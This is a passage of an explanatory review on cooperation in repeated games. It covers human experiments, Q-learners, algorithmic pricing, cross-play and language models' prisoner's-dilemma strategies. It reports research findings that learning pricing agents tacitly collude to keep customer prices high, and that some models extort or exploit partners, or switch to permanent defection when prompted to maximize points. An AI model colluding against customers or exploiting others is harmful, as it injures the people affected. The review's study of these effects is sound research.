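A partner's first-round defection lowered people's cooperation by 56 percentage points if it was against them and by 27 points if it was against someone else. People therefore practiced both direct and indirect reciprocity but reacted about twice as strongly to how they had been treated. This fits Camera and Casari's finding that people strongly tend to punish those who cheated them and pay less attention to how a partner behaved toward others. A first-round defection can't have been punishment for earlier play, so these responses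 don't show whether people would excuse a defection against a cheat.

### The freedom to leave

Honhon and Hyndman let people end a relationship and continue the same game with someone new. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that this reduced cooperation, as theory predicts when people who cheat can move to a partner who doesn't know their history. Some reputation systems restored cooperation. The most effective gave objective information about past behavior and carried it over from one game to the next, so people couldn't start afresh when a game ended.

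The effect of letting people leave a partner depends on what a cheat gets after leaving. In an experiment by Wilson and Wu, people who ended a relationship received an outside payoff instead of a new partner. They more often used strategies that began with cooperation, waited through more bad results before punishing, and tended to punish by leaving rather than by defecting.

### People playing against programs

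Most of these experiments can't separate bad decisions from reasonable doubts about a partner. Someone who defects at δ = 0.9 may have misunderstood the game or may expect the other person to defect. *Facing the Grim Truth* avoids this problem by having people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the person defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Some people defected after a run of cooperation, perhaps hoping to cheat just before the game ended. Others returned to cooperation after defecting, which is pointless because the robot will keep defecting. The study attributes much of this to inattention, along with a lasting bias toward cooperation in some people.

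AI agents may cooperate or defect for different reasons. Tewolde and colleagues tell their language models to maximize their own points, while people in the laboratory bring their own motives and may care what happens to the other player. A model might also defect because it misreads the history or expects its partner to defect. The cooperation rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Changing δ, revealing the partner's strategy or switching the matching rule partway through can help, as it has in experiments with people.

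## Reinforcement learners trained with one partner or with many

A reinforcement learner responds only to rewards it has already received, so whether it learns to cooperate depends on how its partners behave during training.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

Many of these experiments use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, or state. Each estimate is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards, with later rewards discounted by δ. After every round, the algorithm moves one estimate a small step toward

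reward just received + δ × highest estimate in the new state.

The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) applied this method to a social dilemma when most research on reinforcement learning dealt with single agents or agents whose interests coincided. The state consisted of both players' previous moves, so a learner could respond to what its partner had just done.

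Q-learning works well with a partner who never changes. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 0.8. By cooperating, the learner loses one point now but gains two in the next round, which are worth 1.6 after discounting, so its estimates come to favor cooperation. If the partner reacts less strictly to the learner's last move, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by more than 62.5 percentage points.

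Two untrained learners barely respond to each other. Both act almost at random early in training, so a player that cooperates loses a point and gets nothing in return. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that if players always choose at random, the only stable Q-table is one that favors defection in every state. Once both players defect, a learner that tries cooperating on its own gets 0 instead of 1. They would have to switch to cooperation together, but each updates its table as if its partner were a fixed part of the environment.

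The partner is learning too, which causes a second problem. If Ada learns that Ben retaliates, her estimates describe how he behaved when she tested him, and he may have changed since. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy, but this guarantee doesn't extend to two learners in a repeated game. They may never settle on fixed policies, or they may settle on policies that aren't best responses to each other.

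In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learning rule adjusts a policy as if the partner's policy will stay the same. Foerster's rule also accounts for how the adjustment will affect the partner's next update, and how that update will affect the agent's own reward. Ada might then keep retaliating, even though it lowers her own reward somewhat, because it pushes Ben's learning toward cooperation. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Weis and colleagues point out that the method has to assume a particular learning rule for the partner, and that this assumption is wrong if the partner is also shaping its opponent.

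### Fixed pairs that learn to cooperate

Ordinary Q-learners can sometimes learn to cooperate without opponent shaping. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for self-play, where an agent plays against a copy of itself and both players choose their actions from the same Q-table. Under their conditions, the agent moves through three policies as it learns.

| What happened in the last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Pavlov |
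|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Both cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Only one defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Under Pavlov, a player who cheats faces one round of mutual defection, and then both players cooperate again. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one round of punishment is never enough to deter cheating. But if cheating earns 2.5 instead of 3, Pavlov is an equilibrium when δ is above 0.5.

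In this milder game with δ at 0.8, permanent mutual defection is worth 5 points and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 10. The table initially favors defection in every state, but its estimates are too high. As the players defect, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls toward 5. If their estimate for cooperating in that state is between 5 and about 7.2, the estimate for defecting eventually drops below it, and both players cooperate in the same round.

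They have now reached lose-shift. Because the table still favors defection after mutual cooperation, they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls toward the value of this alternation:

(1 + 0.8 × 2)/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 7.2.

If the estimate for cooperating in that state is between 7.2 and 10, it becomes higher than the estimate for defecting, and the players have reached Pavlov. Each further round of mutual cooperation raises that estimate toward 10, so they keep playing Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore a little, and they find similar behavior in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table.

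The shared table makes cooperation much easier to learn, because both players try it in the same round and each earns 2 points on the first attempt. With separate tables, the first learner to cooperate would probably get 0 and lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, a 2025 paper on algorithm designers who compete or collude, cites a proof that Q-learning converges to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only for a narrow range of parameters.

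Learners with separate tables do coordinate in a well-known simulation of price competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two firms each choose one of 15 prices in every round. Each firm gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. This is a social dilemma, but customers pay higher prices when the firms cooperate, which economists call collusion. Each Q-learner sees both prices from the previous round, so it has 225 possible states and 3,375 estimates to learn.

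Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 100 is what a monopolist would earn. They kept each pair together until neither learner's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took several hundred thousand rounds or more. The learners were not programmed to collude and could not communicate, but average profits ended up between 70 and 90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. Collusion remained substantial with three or four firms.

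Two findings suggested that the learners had come to use threats like those in the folk theorem. When the experimenters lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit score fell from over 80 to 16. When they forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. In about half of the sessions in their main example, each learner's policy was a best response to the other's in the states the pair actually reached. But the threats were seldom subgame perfect, because the learners often responded poorly in other states.

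### Testing whether the threats deter cheating

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this reading. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same pricing game and confirmed that a forced price cut leads to a price war and then a return to high prices. But when they forced a firm to raise its price, the other firm usually cut its own price in the same way. They also matched the learners with a program that plays grim trigger and starts by cooperating. Within four rounds, 77% of the learners had undercut the program, and it never cooperated with them again.

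In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every possible starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence that the return to high prices isn't a specific response to cheating. This argument is weaker than it looks, because punishment can deter cheating even if it also follows harmless mistakes. For example, two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every starting point, and Pavlov can be a subgame perfect equilibrium.

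The profit calculation is harder to reconcile with the punishment account. Cutting the price for one round and then returning to the old policy loses money in 92% of pairs, as that account predicts. But a firm that knew exactly how its partner would react could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average with a better plan, often a series of deviations. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain was 10.4%. These learners keep prices high partly because they stop exploring before they find the more profitable deviations.

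Punishment is also hard to measure because when a competitor cuts its price, the most profitable reply in that round is often to cut yours too, even if you don't intend to punish anyone. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), this ordinary reply accounts for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment when the learner could detect the price cut. With that share subtracted, the results neither confirm nor rule out that keeping the same partner leads to more punishment.

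### Meeting a stranger after training

A learner that has acquired a general strategy for sustaining cooperation should be able to use it with other learners trained in the same way. Researchers test this by matching agents that trained separately, a method called cross-play. The table gives three results for pricing agents. On each scale, 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 100 is the monopoly outcome.

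| Experiment | Measure | With training partner | With a stranger | Learning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit | 85 | about 20 at first | Yes |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit | 70–87 | about 0 | No |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price | 67 | 13 | No |

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) matched learners from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers, so all the learners had trained in the same market. With learning off, giving the new pairs more time didn't restore high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an equally large collapse when they matched learners whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so the collapse didn't depend on disagreement about what to charge.

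The problem is how the learners respond to every other combination of prices. Two pairs can charge the same high price but react differently to a price cut, just as two pairs of people might both cooperate but differ on when a punishment should end. A learner from one pair then misreads its new partner's moves, and its replies lead them away from the price both were used to. Many of these replies are also based on little experience, because exploration fades during training and the learners mostly revisit the same few states.

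Cooperation can recover if learning continues. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that profits returned to a fairly high level even without new exploration, but it took so many rounds that they doubt it would be practical in a real market. A firm that could wait that long might still collude. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing, so the time these simulated learners need may be a poor guide to real firms.

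Restricting what the learners could see made high prices more robust. When each one saw only its own last price, profits stayed the same with a stranger as with the training partner, and in some versions of the market they were high. These learners couldn't see a competitor's price, so they couldn't punish it for a price cut. They kept charging high prices with a new partner out of habit, without any threat of punishment to sustain them. Eschenbaum and colleagues worry that firms could coordinate on such design choices without ever discussing prices.

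*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also describes cross-play between different kinds of agent, matching trained Q-learners with a language model. None of the ten runs produced lasting collusion, whether the Q-learner's table was frozen or kept updating. Two language models playing each other took 195 rounds on average to begin colluding. Each mixed run stopped after 1,000 rounds, though, which is very little time for a Q-learner to adjust.

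Agents can overfit to their partners in many games besides pricing. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) is a set of test scenarios that place trained agents in a familiar environment with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar co-players. In a contest based on it, described in *Beyond the high score* (2025), a contestant's score is the average reward of its own agents, rescaled so that 0 matches the worst reference agent and 1 the best. A good score shows that the agents can cope with strangers, but not whether they cooperated with them or took advantage of them.

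### Changing partners during training

Arslan and colleagues tested the effect of changing partners during training, rather than afterward as in cross-play. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis. Four agents played a pricing game like the earlier one. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-table, and the table determined the price. In half of the runs, agents kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the experimenters drew new pairs at random every 50 rounds on average, and the record of recent prices carried over to the new pair. Most experiments with people rematch partners much more often.

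In theory, such infrequent changes should hardly weaken a threat of punishment. A pair had at least a 0.98 probability of staying together for the next round, and the learners' discount factor was 0.95. If only the victim can punish, the effective discount factor is therefore about 0.93, well above the threshold of about 0.4 that Calvano and colleagues give for grim trigger in their version of the game. Yet keeping the same partner raised profits by 27 points on the scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 20 to 35).

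The difference was just as large when the learners couldn't see their competitor's price, with profits of 53 with a permanent partner and 23 with changing partners. These learners couldn't punish a price cut, and a cut would have raised profits immediately in 80% of the tests on permanent pairs. The folk theorem can't explain prices like these, because nothing deters either firm from lowering them.

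Arslan and colleagues suggest that permanent partners' estimates of what each price earns drift upward together. When one firm tries a high price, the other earns more in that round, whatever price it charged. Its estimate for that price rises, although the price may have had little to do with the reward. These gains can reinforce one another between permanent partners, whereas learners with several partners receive them at different times.

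Some follow-up experiments fit this account. The effect disappeared when there were only two learners, who keep meeting each other however often the experimenters redraw the pairs. A single permanent partner raised profits by 23 points compared with full rematching, while about three permanent partners raised them by only 5, which could easily be chance. So the number of partners may matter more than how long each pairing lasts. But only about half of the predictions Arslan and colleagues made from this account came out in the expected direction. They also consider the simpler explanation that a learner with several partners learns a reply to their average behavior, and that this average is more competitive.

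When the learners could see each other's prices, most of the advantage of a permanent partner came from reaching high prices sooner. By the end of training, the remaining 15-point difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Training with three partners didn't prepare learners for strangers. In a version with plain Q-learners, those with changing partners lost 18 points when they met a learner from another run, and those with a permanent partner lost 28, but this difference could also be due to chance.

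### Different partners for whole games

Weis and colleagues trained agents that met a much wider variety of partners, each for a whole game. The agents played half of their games against another learner and half against random programs, without knowing which they faced. Their payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than in the usual game.

Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. The first, a standard method, makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the agent expected. The second trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts toward the actions that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, agents trained on the mixed set of partners ended up cooperating with each other.

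They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training set-up | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and random programs, no identity labels | Cooperation |
| The same partners, but each agent knows which kind it faces | Defection |
| Only another learning agent | Defection |

In the second set-up, the agent received each program's exact cooperation probabilities, or a label showing that its partner was a learner. The results are averages over ten training runs. In the third set-up, the prediction method's network was also pretrained on sequences of random moves instead of games between random programs, so for that method the comparison changed two things at once.

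Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, which they also tested separately. In the first step, adaptation, an agent trained only against random programs learned to work out during the game what kind of program it was facing and to play a best response. The best response is to defect against a program that always cooperates and to cooperate with one that reliably returns cooperation.

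The second step is extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described for the prisoner's dilemma in 2012. In the earlier game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ada could extort Ben by cooperating 75% of the time after he has cooperated and never after he has defected. Each time Ben cooperates, he gives up one point and raises his expected payoff in the next round by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. In a long game, he therefore does best to cooperate almost all the time. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.5 points a round and Ada averages 2.25. Ada is exploiting Ben, but he still does better than under mutual defection.

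This works only if Ben adapts to Ada. To test whether agents would discover this strategy, Weis and colleagues took the adaptive agent from the first step, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's tendency to adapt and took the larger share of the rewards. On the scale of our example, it earned about 1.9 points a round with the prediction method and about 2.25 with the standard method, compared with 2 points for mutual cooperation. With the standard method, however, the agent seems to have found a more complicated trick than ordinary extortion.

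In the third step, mutual extortion, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each had a partner that rewarded cooperation and punished defection, so both adapted by cooperating more during the game. Weight updates then reinforced this change from one game to the next. With the prediction method, the agents moved from trying to exploit each other to cooperating.

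This last step works only if the agents keep adapting to each other. Two copies of Ada's fixed strategy would eventually defect permanently, because each sometimes defects by chance and neither cooperates again after the other defects. With the standard method, the agents at first became more cooperative, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting. Training with the mixed set of partners may help prevent this, because the random programs give agents a continuing reason to adapt.

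This may also explain why identity labels were harmful. An agent that knows it is facing a learner doesn't have to work out anything from its partner's moves. It can use a separate strategy against learners, and if that strategy doesn't respond to what the partner does, the partner gains nothing by cooperating. The agents are then in much the same position as two beginners. Without labels, an agent has to discover how each partner behaves from its moves, so the partner can influence it.

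The experiment supports training with varied partners, but it doesn't suggest that agents will cooperate under rematching, because each partner stayed for a whole game. If partners had changed after every round, Ben would have had no reason to adapt to Ada. The result doesn't conflict with the pricing results of Arslan and colleagues, because their Q-tables contained only rough information about the last round's prices, far too little to identify a partner's strategy from a long history.

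### Leaving, records and language models

Even learners that can't retaliate, like those of Russell and colleagues, may respond to a rule that ends a partnership after any defection, because defectors then keep losing their partners.

The earlier calculation for permanent defectors gives a rough idea of what such learners would be rewarded for. With δ at 0.9, cooperating earns more than defecting only if between one-sixth and one-third of the available partners cooperate. Rewards push the learners toward defection if learning starts below that range, and push the share of cooperators up toward one-third if it starts within it.

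Records pose a similar problem at the start of training. A clean record is useful only if other players treat its owner better, and beginners haven't learned to treat players differently based on their records. They also gain nothing immediately from doing so. Records could still help learners that already cooperate, but showing records to beginners won't by itself teach them to cooperate.

Some researchers now train language models by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. In 2025, Piche and colleagues used a method that Weis and colleagues classify as opponent shaping that explicitly models the partner's next update. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped the small language model in the pricing experiment much less. When Arslan and colleagues trained it without the Q-table, its profit score was 18 with a permanent partner and 11 with changing partners. Choosing prices at random scored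 38.

Weis and colleagues are more hopeful about large language models, because these models already adapt to what they read and have learned from many kinds of human behavior. But their own agents were small networks that played only the prisoner's dilemma.

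## Language models playing repeatedly with the same partner

A language model may know about tit-for-tat from its training text before the first round, unlike a simple reinforcement learner. In experiments with fixed partners, many models cooperate, but their behavior depends heavily on the prompt and on how much of the game's history they see.

### Unforgiving and lenient models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. The models knew the number of rounds in advance. Players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round and defected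 in every later one, which Akata and colleagues describe as unforgiving.

GPT-4 did, however, cooperate in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperated. The program that defected only in the first round was going to cooperate in the other nine whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 90 points in those rounds by defecting and would have earned 72 by cooperating. When the experimenters described this program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the highest possible total of 95.

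Like people, the model became more forgiving when the experimenters told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In the 2023 version of the paper, it then started cooperating again in the third round.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) found much more lenient play. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially slow to retaliate when the program defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the program always cooperated.

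These programs also ignored the model's moves, so every act of cooperation lowered the model's score. The prompt asked the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, so the lenient ones played badly. They probably understood the rules, because they answered most kinds of question about the rules and the history correctly at least 80% of the time.

The two experiments differed in the number of rounds, the wording and how much history the models received, and any of these could have affected the results. But the choice of model clearly matters. Llama 2 took part in both experiments, and in Akata and colleagues' games it never defected, even against a program that defected in all ten rounds and left it with no points. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when the researchers relabeled the options, changed the cover story or made the game longer.

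Testing whether a model responds to threats requires an opponent that reacts to the model's moves. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 well-established strategies. The models scored about as well as the best of these strategies. They tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked and were fairly generous. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds.

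### The strategies of five later models

A single game shows only how a model reacts to what happens in that game. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its choice in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, to find out how it would treat any partner. They asked each question 50 times, with neutral labels for the two options. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers.

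| | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | about 0 | 54 | about 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 on the usual scale. GPT-4o plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Claude punishes a partner's defection for one round and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did during that round.

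Claude's punishment is slightly too weak to deter constant defection. A partner who defects in every round gets 5 when Claude cooperates and 1 when Claude retaliates. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the partner gets the 5 first, so defecting is better if there is any chance that the game will end. GPT-5 has the same weakness because it also returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Pal and colleagues calculate that all five strategies are equilibria if the game never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's are if it has a 1% chance of ending after each round.

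The models didn't exploit these weaknesses when they played one another. Every pair cooperated throughout when the models knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds. When they knew it would last exactly ten, all except GPT-5 still cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round gains points whatever the partner does. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, so it didn't apply the argument from a known last round to the earlier rounds. The other four models cooperated much more in a known last round than the students in Dal Bó's experiment did.

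### The chance of another round

Pal and colleagues also told the models how likely the game was to end after each round, with probabilities equivalent to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude kept the same strategy at every δ, and Llama always played grim trigger. As δ fell, Gemini became less likely to start cooperating or to continue after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after cheating its partner or after mutual defection. GPT-4o's answers showed no clear trend.

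Gemini and GPT-5 changed in the direction theory predicts, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of these values of δ, while Llama played one at all of them. Grim trigger deters cheating in this game whenever δ is at least 0.5, so a player who uses it has no reason to change its behavior within this range. An experimenter would need a δ below 0.5 to test whether models stop cooperating when grim trigger no longer deters cheating.

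People would probably respond more strongly. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger is the better choice here only if a player is certain that the partner uses it too. When cooperation requires that much confidence, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a single round, whereas Llama cooperated from the start.

The experiments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) consisted of seven tournaments with more than 30,000 decisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. In one game described in the paper, a Gemini model faced a 75% chance that the game would end after each round. The chance of another round, δ, was therefore 0.25, which is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

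The model argued for cooperating anyway. It gave the expected length of the game as four rounds, but the correct figure is about 1.3. If the game had lasted four rounds on average, δ would have been 0.75 and the argument would have been reasonable. A model can evidently use the right theory and still get the arithmetic wrong, though one explanation doesn't show how often this happens.

### Payoffs and the wording of the goal

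The five models in Pal and colleagues' experiments responded more consistently to payoffs than to δ. In another set of games, mutual cooperation earned 10 points, being cheated earned 0, mutual defection earned x and cheating earned 10 + x. Cooperation mostly fell as x rose from 0 to 10, though not always smoothly. Claude kept its usual strategy until x reached 10, where mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection. One round of punishment can't deter cheating when x is above 5, and with few exceptions the models' strategies stopped being equilibria at about x = 5.

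The wording of the prompt could change how the models played. The standard prompt already defined a player's final reward as its total number of points. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Constant defection is an equilibrium, but two copies of such a model earn only 1 point each per round, instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Llama and GPT-5 kept strategies that allow cooperation. All five models switched to permanent defection when instructed to exploit the other agent as much as possible.

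Newer models also follow instructions about how cooperative to be. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini produce strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model's neutral strategies cooperated with one another 88% to 100% of the time, while its aggressive strategies did so from 0% of the time to 41%, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

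A model's cooperation rate therefore depends partly on the experimenter's wording, which affects comparisons with people and between experiments. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, tell their models to maximize their own total points, an instruction much like the one that made three of these five models defect.

### Longer histories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that language models often cooperate less when they see more of the past rounds. Players need to remember the past to retaliate, but in theory a longer history shouldn't make cooperation harder, because they can always ignore the older rounds and use whatever strategy worked with a shorter history.

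They tested seven open models in the same four games that Tewolde and colleagues use. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, they told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same partners, and asked them to aim for the highest long-run total and to reason before choosing. The models saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds, depending on the setting. Each setting had three runs.

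The table gives average cooperation across the seven models, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results. The last column shows how many models they classify as cooperating less with longer histories.

| Game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Models that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 98% | 87% | 2 of 7 |
| Public goods | 14% | 78% | 51% | 5 of 7 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 74% | 39% | 5 of 7 |
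| Trust game | 4% | 58% | 23% | 6 of 7 |

A short history raised cooperation a lot, but longer histories then lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In 16 of these 18, cooperation fell by more than ten percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds, so few were borderline.

The best-known example is GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell from 92.1% with two rounds of history to 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80. This drop was unusual for that game, because five of the other models cooperated in practically every round no matter how long the history was, and Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 97% to 85%.

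The same model can behave very differently in another game. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see at least one past round, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 92.7% when it could see two rounds to 7.3% when it could see 80. No model is therefore immune to long histories in every game, and tests that use only the prisoner's dilemma will miss much of the problem.

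Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which long memories reduced cooperation among people too. But a language model reads an exact transcript, so with an 80-round history it rereads a defection, and any retaliation that followed, for 80 rounds.

### Why longer histories reduce cooperation

A long history might reduce cooperation because it makes the prompt longer or because of the events it contains. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game history at 80 rounds but replaced the 78 oldest with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, leaving only the last two rounds real.

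| Cooperation in the trust game | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Prompt length can't explain the decline, since the prompts in the last two columns are equally long. The experiment removes old defections and adds evidence of cooperation at the same time, so it doesn't prove that the defections caused the decline. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with two real rounds alone, so the invented history must have had an effect of its own.

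A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, partly separates these effects. Its invented history mixed mutual cooperation and mutual defection in proportions based on real play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time with this mixed history and 42% with a purely cooperative one. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 94% and 99% of the time, so the invented defections had little effect on it.

Liu and colleagues also paired a copy of a model that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the longer history cooperated less in all five models they tested, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. Both copies were in the same game, so the difference can't come from one of them starting with an easier partner. In the three-player public goods game, adding copies with long histories lowered cooperation in some models, but Llama-4-Scout groups with a mix of long and short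 histories cooperated more than groups with only short ones.

Cooperation may also decline because long histories draw the models' attention away from the future. Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning. At 80 rounds, about half of the relevant words were forward-looking, such as "future" and "long-term", in the settings where cooperation survived, compared with about a third in the settings where it declined. As histories grew, words about cooperation became rarer, but words about betrayal and risk didn't become much more common. These counts can't establish a cause, because a model describing a cooperative game will naturally use more words about cooperation.

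To test the idea directly, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, meaning that they trained it further, on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose in every game:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
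| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The improvement carried over to three games with different options that weren't in the training examples, so the model didn't just memorize which label to choose. But it may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, yet 98% of those that passed a strict filter for forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. Two copies of the model would score 100% in these games whether they always cooperate or think carefully about the future. To know which the model learned, we would need to know whether it still punishes a partner who defects. If it doesn't, any partner other than a copy of itself could exploit it.

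All seven models are also smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and the largest has about 120 billion parameters. Stronger models may react less to an old defection, but Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether they do. Cooperation in the trust game still fell from 51% to 7% for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models they tested. Unless a model has been tested with longer histories, its cooperation rate with a short one is a poor guide to how it will behave in a long relationship. Tewolde and colleagues' three-round history is close to the lengths at which Liu and colleagues' models cooperated most.

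### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

According to Liu and colleagues, two earlier papers found that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models. These are Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of public goods games. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models may differ in other ways.

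Liu and colleagues therefore also ran their games with a prompt that asked for the action alone. They emphasize the largest differences. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without written reasoning and in only 7% of rounds with it. Some differences went the other way, however. Gemma-3-12B never cooperated in the public goods game without reasoning and cooperated 53% of the time with it. Averages calculated over all seven models and four games give a more balanced picture:

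| History shown | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 23% |
| 2 rounds | 75% | 77% |
| 80 rounds | 60% | 50% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation most when the models saw no history. Without history, nobody could retaliate, so defecting was the best way to earn points. When the models saw two rounds of history, they could retaliate, and reasoning made almost no difference on average. So even if reasoning reduces cooperation in single rounds, it may not do so between fixed partners.

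Reasoning did make the effect of long histories worse. Between 2 and 80 rounds, average cooperation fell by 27 percentage points with written reasoning and by 15 without it. But reasoning can't be the only cause, since cooperation fell in both cases. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, went from 97% to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma when it gave only its action. (OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so asking for the action alone may not have stopped them from reasoning.)

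The two GPT-OSS models give some support to the claim that reasoning models cooperate less. With 80 rounds of history, they cooperated least of the seven models on average across the four games, 8% of the time for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one. But with two rounds of history, the larger model averaged 90%, more than all but one of the others. Two models from a single developer are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of their training.

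Results from newer models don't show a general decline in cooperation either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before answering, cooperated in nearly all of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. The neutral strategies from Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always cooperated. However, the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning in these experiments.

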